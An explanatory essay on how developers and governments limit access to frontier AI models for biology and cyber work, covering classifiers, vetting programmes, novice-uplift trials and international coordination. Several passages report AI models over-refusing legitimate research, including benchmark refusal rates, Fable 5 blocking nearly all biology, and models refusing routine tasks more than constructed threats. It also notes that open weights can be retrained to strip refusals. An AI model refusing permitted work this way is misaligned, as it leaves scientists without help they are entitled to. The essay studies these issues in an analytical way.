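# Limiting access to powerful AI systems while keeping them useful for science, and the case for international cooperation

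## The problem and the terms used to discuss it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and scientists use them for work in biology, medicine and computer security. The abilities that make them useful in these fields are dual-use, meaning they can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. A model that can help design a vaccine can also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, and a model that finds software flaws can help engineers fix them or intruders exploit them. Developers and, more recently, governments have responded by limiting who may use certain models and for what. The main difficulty is doing this without shutting out the researchers who have the most to gain from the models.

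A virologist working on a vaccine might ask a model how changes in a virus's surface protein affect the protection that existing antibodies give. Someone who hopes to cause an outbreak could ask the same question in the same words, so the text alone can't distinguish the two users. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025), a proposal for opening sensitive topics to users with the right credentials, attributes the difficulty to current safety systems' lack of trustworthy information about who is asking and why. Asking users for a reason doesn't solve this, since the attacker can also claim to be a virologist. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a first-person account on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the question of whether a model could deduce that a user's intention is good. It could not do so from one sentence. A long exchange would reveal more, but a patient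 attacker could keep lying throughout it.

### Two kinds of error

A developer who receives that question can err by answering the attacker or by turning the virologist away. The second mistake is called a false refusal: the system declines a legitimate request or passes it to a weaker model.

Developers usually leave part of the decision to a classifier, a separate program that scans requests or answers and flags or blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The classifier in effect gives each request a score, and the developer sets the threshold above which the system refuses. If the developer lowers the threshold, fewer attackers get answers, but so do fewer virologists. Raising it does the reverse. Identical questions get identical scores, so no threshold can separate the pair above.

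Whether an AI system should answer a question depends on the chance that the person asking is an attacker (*p*), the harm that an answer would add in that case (*H*), and the benefit if the person is honest (*B*). Answering does more good than harm on average when (1 − *p*) × *B* is larger than *p* × *H*. If one asker in 10,000 is an attacker, refusing is right only when the harm is more than about 10,000 times the benefit. Most questions fall below that threshold, but a question whose answer would bring someone closer to starting a pandemic may not.

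The one in 10,000 is an invented figure, and *p* is very hard to estimate, but the calculation helps to show what a developer can work on. *H* covers only the uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with the resources they already had. An answer available in any university library therefore adds little to *H*. The value of *p* differs from person to person, and good evidence that the asker runs a virology laboratory lowers it. The developer can then answer questions that it should refuse to a stranger. This is the argument for vetting, which means checking who an applicant is and what the work is. Better information about the person or the request can reduce both kinds of error, while moving the line reduces one only by increasing the other.

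LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested AI agents on routine research tasks and on "red-team" tasks that imitate threats. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the red-team tasks, and Anthropic's Opus models refused the most in both sets. When the testers asked for the tasks directly, models refused legitimate research more often than the constructed threats. This is worse than a trade-off between blocking threats and allowing legitimate research, and it suggests that the safeguards react to something other than danger. However, LatchBio wrote the threats itself, and a different set could give a different comparison.

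According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched its model Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and it expected that many legitimate users would end up with a less capable model. Anthropic later loosened the block, and The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that about 85% fewer biology requests are now passed to the less capable model. Readers can't tell from that figure alone whether more attackers now get answers. Perhaps none do if the classifier became better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones, but some might if Anthropic just made it less strict.

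### How people reach a model

All of this assumes that users can reach the model only through the developer, which depends on who holds the weights. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can run and alter the model.

A developer can keep the weights, run the model only for itself, and share selected results. DeepMind did this early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when it gave biologists AlphaFold 2's predictions of the virus's protein structures but no way to run the system. A developer can also keep the weights on its own servers and offer the model as a service, free or for a fee, through a web page or an interface that other programs can call. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight.

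When a model is used in-house or offered as a service, every request passes through machines that the developer controls. The developer can decline a request, keep a record of it, close an account, or withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous. It loses these controls when a user downloads the model. The user doesn't have to run the classifier, can retrain the model to remove the refusals the developer trained into it, and can pass the file to others. The developer will probably never hear of it and cannot recall the copies. But a download also lets scientists take the model apart, adapt it to an unusual problem, and keep using the same version for years.

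As a middle ground, a developer can release a copy of a model with built-in restrictions, such as weights that work only with a secret key or changes that make retraining ruin the model. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, reviews several such techniques and calls the effort "an uphill struggle", because the software runs on the user's own computer.

### Structured access

Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, named the service model "structured access" and developed its theory. OpenAI was already offering its language model GPT-3 to approved users through an interface, partly for commercial reasons and partly out of concern about uses such as mass-produced disinformation. Shevlane defined structured access as a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system. The developer has to prevent harmful use, whether or not the user intends the harm, and keep users from getting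 around the limits by modifying the system or building a copy of it.

He calls the measures against harmful use "use controls". Some are built into the software, such as training a model so that it never learns a dangerous skill, and others are procedural. A developer that does not want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, which would make the model somewhat less useful to everyone else, or it could vet its users and turn away those who want a diagnosis tool. Vetted access, in which approved people get abilities that the public version withholds, is a procedural control. Controls on modification and reproduction protect the use controls, because users could otherwise retrain the model to remove its limits.

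Shevlane argues at length that withholding information is a poor substitute for controlling access to a tool. AI researchers had been debating which parts of their work to publish, but he thought this question too narrow because software is both information that people can read and copy and a tool they can use. He sees no amount of "how to" information that allows only good uses, because people know either too little to use the technology at all or enough to use it as they like. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot whose makers at Microsoft worried about offensive output and published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either could not generate replies or found replacement code online and had a working chatbot. Developers can avoid this problem by letting people use the tool without giving them the information, much as a building's owner can issue keycards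 that open only certain rooms while keeping control of the locks.

Cloud services suit the idea because providers can set rules outside the model and change them over time. OpenAI sorted uses of GPT-3 into those it considered generally safe, such as extracting keywords, those it banned, such as spam, and those it judged case by case. A provider can also offer different tiers to different users, cap the number of queries and watch for violations. In a shorter summary, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane adds that a technology's effects are often irreversible by the time they are clear, but a developer that has kept the weights can still narrow or withdraw access.

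He acknowledged that research would lose something. Scientists with an open model can modify it and inspect its internal workings, but a plain question-and-answer interface permits neither. He proposed restoring some of this access through the developer. Researchers could request modifications for the developer to vet, or submit an analysis program for the developer to run on the model and return the results. Approved academics could have special logins and access to saved versions from earlier stages of training. He left open how much of a model's internal workings a developer can expose before somebody is able to rebuild it. Hosting also costs money that many academic laboratories lack, so he suggested a shared hub. The power to withdraw a model has a drawback too, since nobody can repeat an experiment on a hosted model after the developer has changed or retired it.

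An obvious objection to structured access is that it gives a great deal of power to a few companies with products to sell. Shevlane replies that publishing a model lets people use it but gives them no say in how others use it, and that many AI tools would mostly strengthen those who already have power. An employee, for example, cannot use a workplace surveillance system to monitor the boss. Both points seem right, but they do not make the companies better judges of who deserves access. Shevlane relies on governments or independent bodies to set the rules for that, so the strength of his reply depends on how good those rules are.

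### Hassabis's statement of the problem

Demis Hassabis has raised this problem in public more often than most people in the industry. He co-founded DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, and ran Google DeepMind until August 2026. He then became its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, according to AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). In June 2025 he told Eadicicco and Stewart (2025), in *Google’s DeepMind CEO has two worries when it comes to AI*, that one big question was "how do we restrict access to these systems, powerful systems to bad actors" while enabling good actors to do amazing things. He called it "a really hard conundrum to solve" in an interview with Perrigo (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. A year later, at Stanford,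 he asked advocates of open-source AI how they planned to deal with the "bad actor problem", according to The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026).

DeepMind put AlphaFold's predicted structures for some 200 million proteins in a free public database. In a conversation at Stanford, Hassabis said that about three million researchers use AlphaFold, and that DeepMind alone could have explored only a small part of what the structures made possible (McDowell, 2026). This is one of the best arguments for wide access, and it shows how much research a restriction can prevent. It applies only in part to frontier models, because they take questions on any subject, while the database returns protein structures.

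Hassabis gives several reasons why the answer has to be international. He told Perrigo that AI systems can spread around the world wherever they are built and can affect people almost everywhere. In London in June 2025, he said that many countries now do the research or host the data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *Global cooperation on AI necessary but 'difficult' in today's geopolitical context*. He also told Axios (2025) that without common rules, "you'll get nations competing". The first reason bears most directly on access. An attacker whom one company refuses can go to another or download an open-weight model, so a refusal protects people only until an unrestricted model can do the same. In July 2026, Hassabis guessed that open models could have today's cyber abilities, and graver biological and nuclear ones, within 18 months, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis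 calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He offered this as a warning, without a calculation behind it, and his employer sells closed models that compete with open ones.

Hassabis describes an international problem, but his proposed remedy starts with an American institution. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a US standards body that would test frontier models before release, whatever their country of origin and whether open or closed, as a starting point for shared international standards. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* objects that it is unclear why China would heed such a body, when China has called for a global organisation open to all countries. The essay also leaves half of Hassabis's question unanswered, because testing can show that a model is dangerous in the wrong hands, but someone must still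 decide who should be denied access. The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’* (2026) reports that he said in Dublin in October 2026 that some sort of international standards body would eventually be needed.

### Who counts as a good actor

The term "good actor" can apply to a person, an institution or a project. Sometimes it describes a person, such as a virologist with a publication record. Even then, honesty is not quite enough, because Shevlane's definition of harmful use includes accidents. Often, though, the developer will deal with a university or company that vouches for its staff, and a respected university has thousands of members whom it knows only slightly. The developer can also judge the project. OpenAI's categories for GPT-3 sorted uses rather than people, and *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* proposes granting users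 access to particular categories of knowledge, so that clearance for one topic would not give access to others.

The bad actors Hassabis describes range from individuals to "rogue nations", and Shevlane wanted developers to be able to refuse governments that would use AI for political repression. People disagree far more about which states should be refused access than about which virologists should. Google once promised DeepMind that DeepMind's technology would never be used for military purposes, but it now sells that technology to the armed forces of the United States and Israel, among others. Hassabis told Perrigo that the change was justified because the world has become more dangerous and democratic values are under threat. A rival government would not accept that argument.

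Governments have begun to decide for themselves who counts as a good actor. Axios reports that in June 2026 an American export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and that OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. A virologist with a clean record, working on a vaccine at a careful laboratory, may still not qualify if Washington distrusts her country.

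Whoever restricts a model has to decide which abilities to withhold, who gets access, and what each group may ask. They also have to monitor how people use the system and keep others from copying it. Further questions are how long the restriction can last, what one government can achieve alone, what an agreement between states would have to contain, and how to get states to sign it.

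## Deciding which capabilities to restrict

A developer has to start with a particular harm rather than restrict all of biology or computer security, because nearly all the work in both fields is harmless. For example, if the harm is someone with no laboratory training releasing a dangerous virus, the developer should ask what stops people from doing that today. A model that explains instructions well is a serious problem if most people would fail because they couldn't find or understand the instructions, but it matters less if most would fail because their cell cultures kept dying.

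The developer should next measure whether the model gets people past the step that stops them. It should compare the model with search engines, textbooks and videos, because it is looking for uplift, the help a model gives beyond what people can already get elsewhere. The developer then needs to set a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which it commits to adding safeguards, and state what it will do when a model crosses it. It might screen requests on the topic with a classifier, admit only vetted users, or keep the model to itself. It should decide all this before the test results come in, because a company with a finished model and customers waiting has strong reasons to move the threshold.

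### What stops most people

Specialists disagree about which step in making a biological weapon is hardest. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that instructions are easy to find but hard to carry out. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. Olvera's example is pipetting, or moving small amounts of liquid, which students sometimes attempt more than 50 times before it works. Biologists learn such skills from a mentor at the bench, so a model that only produces text should be of limited help.

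Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They write for SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk. They estimate that a novice can learn manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it, while diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. They also claim that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. Most of their argument depends on this claim, which outsiders can't easily check without details that nobody should publish.

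### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, models did very well on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do. Nobody knew how much these models would help a beginner in a real laboratory.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised controlled trial to test whether large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots, help novices with laboratory biology. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the latest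 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the results are closer to a measure of what the models could do than of what the public could get from them.

The participants worked on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. They produced a harmless virus that can't replicate by itself. They weren't given a protocol, so they had to work out the methods and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who scored the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

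The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that is far from statistically significant. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

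| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

People with access to AI models did somewhat better at four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was significant when the researchers counted everyone who had started. The model group grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also split the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group than of the other group had reached the step.

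Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI models as without, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with novices being anywhere from about a quarter less likely to succeed with AI models to over two and a half times as likely. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

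The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish the core tasks. Because so few participants finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result therefore doesn't show that the models made no difference, but it makes a very large difference unlikely for these models and these users. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build such models, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design.

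The trial partly supports both accounts of tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet-only group kept human cells alive through repeated transfers, a task the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. That fits what Jia and colleagues say about basic skills. But very few people in either group completed the whole sequence, even though they had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials. A real attacker would have neither advantage, but might work for much longer than 156 hours.

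### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Most of the people in the model group who failed to assemble DNA had used the wrong pieces or the wrong method, although the first results suggested that they lacked practical skill. Of the 60 who requested materials for the task, 56 appeared to have asked for the right ones, but only 12 succeeded. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for SecureBio and RAND, an American research organisation, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They found that many participants had requested several pieces of DNA, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used a combination that could not work and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose plans could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded.

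Choosing the pieces is done on a computer and takes no manual skill, but the models often got it wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's organisers, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Participants with models seem to have noticed the problem, because they came to think less of the models' help as the weeks passed, while those without became more convinced that they were missing out. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

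This matters for newer models because a developer can fix bad advice much faster than a beginner can develop manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and that the older models also performed much worse than the newer ones on badly written questions. They expect that repeating the trial could show more uplift.

If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task, or 32%, against 18% in the internet-only group. That would be a real increase, but less than a doubling. This rough estimate may be too high, because people who spotted the right pieces despite bad advice were probably better than average at the bench too. But it also leaves out any help a newer model might give with the bench work, for instance by examining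 a photograph of a failing culture.

### Tests on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect with models of the same generation. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, they gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, drawn from eight sets of tasks relevant to biological security, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people with backgrounds such as English or philosophy answered the written and multiple-choice questions, working with models on one task and without them on the next. The other 47, who had scientific or technical training and could program, did the coding tasks. Most did just one, either with models or without.

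Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to a little over 17% with them, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult troubleshooting questions, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without them, while experts scored 22%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. The comparison with experts deserves some caution because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, and the written results are based on ten people.

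The models alone often did better than novices using them. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people did not use the models to their full potential, so a skilled user might gain more. They also report that 89.6% of the participants with models did not indicate any difficulty getting past the safeguards. That figure counts everyone who didn't mention a problem, so it is not a test of the safeguards.

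One team found a large effect and the other almost none, partly because of how well people did without AI. They got only about 5% of the computer problems right, which left plenty of room for a model to help. In the laboratory, the internet group could watch videos of the techniques, which was often enough for growing cells. In one of the computer tasks, a long virology exercise, participants received the key scientific paper at the start, and the two groups did about equally well (53% with models and 58% without). Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper already supplied the information the models would otherwise have found.

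The scoring also differed. Each question on a written test counts separately, whereas in the laboratory one wrong choice could spoil a week's work, and a participant had to succeed at three hard tasks to count as a success. The transcripts show that the laboratory group also received bad advice on a problem they could have solved at a desk, so it is too simple to say that models help with thinking but not with handling liquids.

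### The thresholds developers use

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards in 2025, before these results were available, because, as Hindustan Times reports, they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons. That is a much lower standard of proof than showing that the models would help, and a company can meet it with written tests alone. The laboratory trial would not have changed the companies' conclusion, since its interval includes a doubling.

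OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model counts as High if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. It counts as Critical if it could help an expert make a dangerous new one, or if it could do the work itself with almost no human involvement. Anthropic similarly uses CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. Both companies separate the risk of more people making known weapons from the risk of a few people making worse ones.

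OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent. Turner's newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* notes that the company also treats GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, as High and gives it to vetted partners. So crossing this threshold has led OpenAI to add safeguards and select users, but has not stopped a release.

A developer can learn little about the upper levels from either trial, because both tested novices. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, points out that AI agents can increasingly run biological design software on their own, and that an expert can use them to try far more designs than before. Measuring this effect would require a trial with trained biologists, and a safe one would be hard to design because it would test the ability to make something new and dangerous.

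### Whether the biological evidence justifies limits

Critics of the restrictions have a reasonable case. In the one large trial that put novices in a real laboratory, AI did not help them complete the core tasks. Specialists and practised forecasters had predicted that 27% of the novices with AI and 12% of those with only the internet would complete them. They overestimated both what novices could do and what the models would add, so their intuitions are a poor substitute for data. The restrictions also cause harms that nobody disputes, such as halting a virologist's work when a request is refused.

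Defenders reply that the trials lag behind the models. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published results for models from the previous summer. As of November 2026, no laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to be public, and Rodriguez and colleagues still described such a trial as yet to come. Turner reports an argument from Jasper Götting of SecureBio that a trial large enough to give a clear answer costs millions and goes out of date when the next model appears. Götting adds that missing a real danger in biology does far more harm than raising a false alarm.

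The reply is right about timing, but a developer could use the same argument to keep any restriction forever, because there will always be a newer model that nobody has tested in a laboratory. A developer that relies on this argument should say which result would persuade it to loosen the restriction.

Götting suggests that researchers record in detail how people use a model during one expensive trial, find the points where it helped or misled them, and turn those points into cheap tests for every later model. The work on the transcripts comes close to this. It identified a specific error, and anyone can now check whether a new model still makes it. Passing such a test would show that one known obstacle had gone, but it wouldn't prove that novices succeed.

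The best available answer to how much uplift would be worth worrying about is a set of opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters linked a future finding of fivefold uplift to a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The pooled estimate for mid-2025 models and the top of its interval are both well below fivefold. But the forecasters were guessing at the doubling, and doubling even a small chance of a pandemic adds a lot of expected harm.

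On this evidence, limits on the most dangerous topics seem justified for now, because they hardly affect most biologists and the possible harm is enormous. The evidence does not support blocking biology in general. It is also less independent than it looks from the number of publications, because SecureBio built the virology test, contributed authors to the computer study and took part in the work on the transcripts. SecureBio also argues publicly that laboratory inexperience is a weak barrier. This doesn't make its findings wrong, but replication by a second group would be valuable.

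### Measuring computer attacks

Capabilities are easier to measure in computer security because the model can do the work itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models with a simulated 32-step attack on a network. Such a test doesn't require volunteers, a laboratory or eight weeks. Testers can run it many times to see how far a model gets, then repeat it on the next model, so the evidence doesn't have to lag a year behind the models.

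Completing a simulated attack shows what a model can do, but its uplift also depends on what an attacker could already do with existing tools. The model might only speed up a professional's work, while allowing a beginner who could complete none of the steps alone to carry out the whole attack. Before turning a score into a threshold, a developer therefore needs to know how well people of different skill levels do without the model. A simulated network can also be easier to attack than a real one, where staff may notice an intruder and stop the attack partway through. Failed attempts are useful too if testers record where the model stopped. If it always fails at the same step, developers can check whether the next model gets past it.

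### A narrow topic or a whole model

Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer can block the dangerous topic or withhold the model. SecureBio has tried to set the boundaries for biology with a test called BioTIER. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) reports that specialists wrote 542 prompts and sorted them into three tiers. One covers a narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, which SecureBio thinks developers should restrict. Another covers risky research that verified scientists should be able to access, and the third covers biology that should be open to everyone.

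Restricting by topic does not affect most scientists, provided the classifier can recognise the topic. This appears to be improving, according to SecureBio's figures. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, answered 37% of the prompts in the open tier on 29 October 2026 and 57% a week later, while still refusing about 99% of the prompts that it should refuse to answer for the general public. Anthropic evidently loosened its block without letting through more of the dangerous prompts in the test. But the model still failed to answer more than four in ten questions that SecureBio considers suitable for anyone. The test also uses a fixed list of prompts, so it does not show whether the block would stop a determined person who rephrases a request or spreads it over many harmless-looking questions.

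Withholding the whole model avoids having to recognise dangerous topics, but it also blocks every other use, including by cancer researchers and schoolteachers who would never ask about those topics. Withholding the model makes more sense when the dangerous ability is hard to separate from the useful one. In biology, a developer can list the few pathogens and techniques that worry it most, but such a list is harder to draw up in computer security, because repairing flaws and exploiting them both require general programming skill. That is a good reason to begin with selected users, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model in Project Glasswing.

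The choice can also change over time. A developer that doesn't yet trust its classifier can start with a wide block, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and narrow it as the classifier improves. The risk is that nobody outside the company can make it narrow the block, but regular public tests such as SecureBio's at least show whether it is doing so. SecureBio's middle tier, in which topics are open only to verified researchers, requires both a good classifier and someone to decide who those researchers are.

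## Deciding who is let in

A developer can invite the users it trusts or let people apply. It can approve a person, an organisation or a single project, and the approval can expire or last until someone withdraws it. If the developer approves only the virologist whose question looks just like an attacker's, it has to check each of her colleagues separately. Approving her university is quicker, but it admits people the developer knows nothing about. Approving her project tells the developer what she plans to do, but experiments often lead somewhere unexpected, and she would have to apply again if hers did.

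Someone also has to do the checking. An AI company can look at a passport and a list of publications, but the virologist's employer knows far more about how she behaves at work, and only a government can search criminal and intelligence records. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI tried most of these arrangements, starting with nearly opposite approaches.

### Access by invitation

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to publicly release Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and began by inviting selected organisations to use it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave the model to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had models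 as good. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

Anthropic's staff had already used the model to find thousands of software flaws that the developers didn't know about. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

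Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by early June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. This is the company's own count, and it doesn't show how many of those flaws the partners would have found with a model already on sale. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* notes that some security experts argue many of the flaws AI tools find are neither new nor easy to exploit. Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it, so the number of flaws patched would be a better measure of the project's success. Anthropic itself said that confirming, reporting and patching flaws had become the bottleneck.

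In June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, adding industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each organisation first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic chose organisations where an attack on their code could cause a catastrophe, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

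This is a sensible way to ration a scarce and dangerous tool, because a repair to widely used software protects everyone who runs it. But it favours large organisations by design. A regional hospital will never affect 100 million people. It benefits when its suppliers fix their products, but nobody is checking the software its own staff wrote. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the best cyber tools, and it had admitted about 200, at most one in a thousand.

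Anthropic has since given more people access without having to fully trust each of them. In August it let customers with enterprise plans run Mythos 5, the successor model, inside its security product, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Customers run the product on their own code and receive a list of flaws and suggested patches. Someone who can only request a scan has fewer opportunities for misuse than someone who can ask the model anything, so Anthropic doesn't need to know as much about them.

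### Access by application

OpenAI preferred to let people apply for access. Soon after Glasswing began, OpenAI announced plans to extend its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, provided they passed its checks. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, said that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Axios. But OpenAI at first limited its most permissive model to selected security companies, organisations and researchers.

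OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak, and in August it introduced two levels of access, Blue and Red. Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software. Red is for people who attack systems with the owner's permission to check whether a flaw can be exploited. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that on the company's own test of advanced requests, a general model with Blue access completed 2%, while the specialised model available through Red completed 95%.

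The rules that OpenAI had in place in November 2026 were as follows.

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations, and individuals aged 18 or over | Businesses and enterprises; a few individuals have exceptions |
| Checks | For individuals: proof of identity, a paid plan and a physical security key. For organisations: a review of the organisation, its security work and its intended use | A separate approval with stricter checks and access controls |
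| What approval opens | Fewer refusals on some general models | Fewer refusals on general models, including the newest, and use of GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Further approval | None for the models covered | Needed for GPT-6 Cyber |

A physical security key is a small device that users must have with them when signing in, so a thief who has only the password can't get into the account. The key protects the account from intruders but doesn't show whether its user is honest. At both levels, members may test only systems that they own or have permission to test, and they may not pass their access on to customers. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. Once OpenAI has approved an organisation, the organisation's own administrators do part of the vetting by deciding which staff or projects get the extra abilities.

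OpenAI also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which has little to do with whether the applicant is dangerous. It could accept one applicant and reject another who is equally trustworthy but less influential. That is hard to reconcile with Matin's remark about winners and losers.

The two companies' approaches have since become more alike. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which had given approved security teams looser safeguards on its less powerful models. Teams can now apply for one of three levels, all of which include a Mythos model, and the Glasswing members are moving to a level called Specialized Access. OpenAI has become stricter as its models have improved. Someone with Blue access gets the ordinary safeguards on the newest models, and individuals can't apply for Red. Neither company's original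 approach suited every user, because Anthropic could not have invited hundreds of thousands of organisations one by one, and an identity check is weak protection for the most dangerous abilities.

### Approving a laboratory

In biology, access depends much more on the institution. In April 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, only for qualified customers in the United States (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). Applicants had to show that they did legitimate health research and had strong governance and security. The first partners included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna and the non-profit Allen Institute, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *OpenAI’s GPT-Rosalind*.

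The model first became available abroad for work on defence against disease. According to *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026), OpenAI started a programme in late May that sponsors access for outside developers of pandemic-preparedness tools. It also offered the model to selected American and allied government partners and to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes the sponsorship programme as open to qualified applicants worldwide.

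By November, OpenAI offered two levels of access. The Discovery level is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. The Research level is for work at the frontier of biology and includes a newer model that only a limited number of organisations can use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, an organisation needs an Enterprise or Business agreement to apply, and a member authorised to represent it must describe the research and intended use.

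The head of a laboratory at an American university can apply through another route, and approval covers only that laboratory. A laboratory at a university in Kenya can't use this route and would need a commercial agreement or a project that fits the biodefence programme.

OpenAI makes the employer's role explicit in its separate programme for organisations that want to use its general models for biology with fewer obstacles. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants attest to arrangements including channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person who watches for insider threats. They must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse. Involving the employer makes sense because a colleague is more likely than a distant company to notice that someone has started asking strange questions. But while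 a university or drug company already has most of these arrangements, a start-up with four scientists would have to create them, and could hardly assign one of the four to watch for insider threats.

Anthropic began giving vetted professionals access to more of its models' abilities in biology in September 2026, Hindustan Times reports. Researchers apply through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which is also a route to the company's most capable model for biology, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The programme reportedly approves teams for a year at a time and individual projects for six months.

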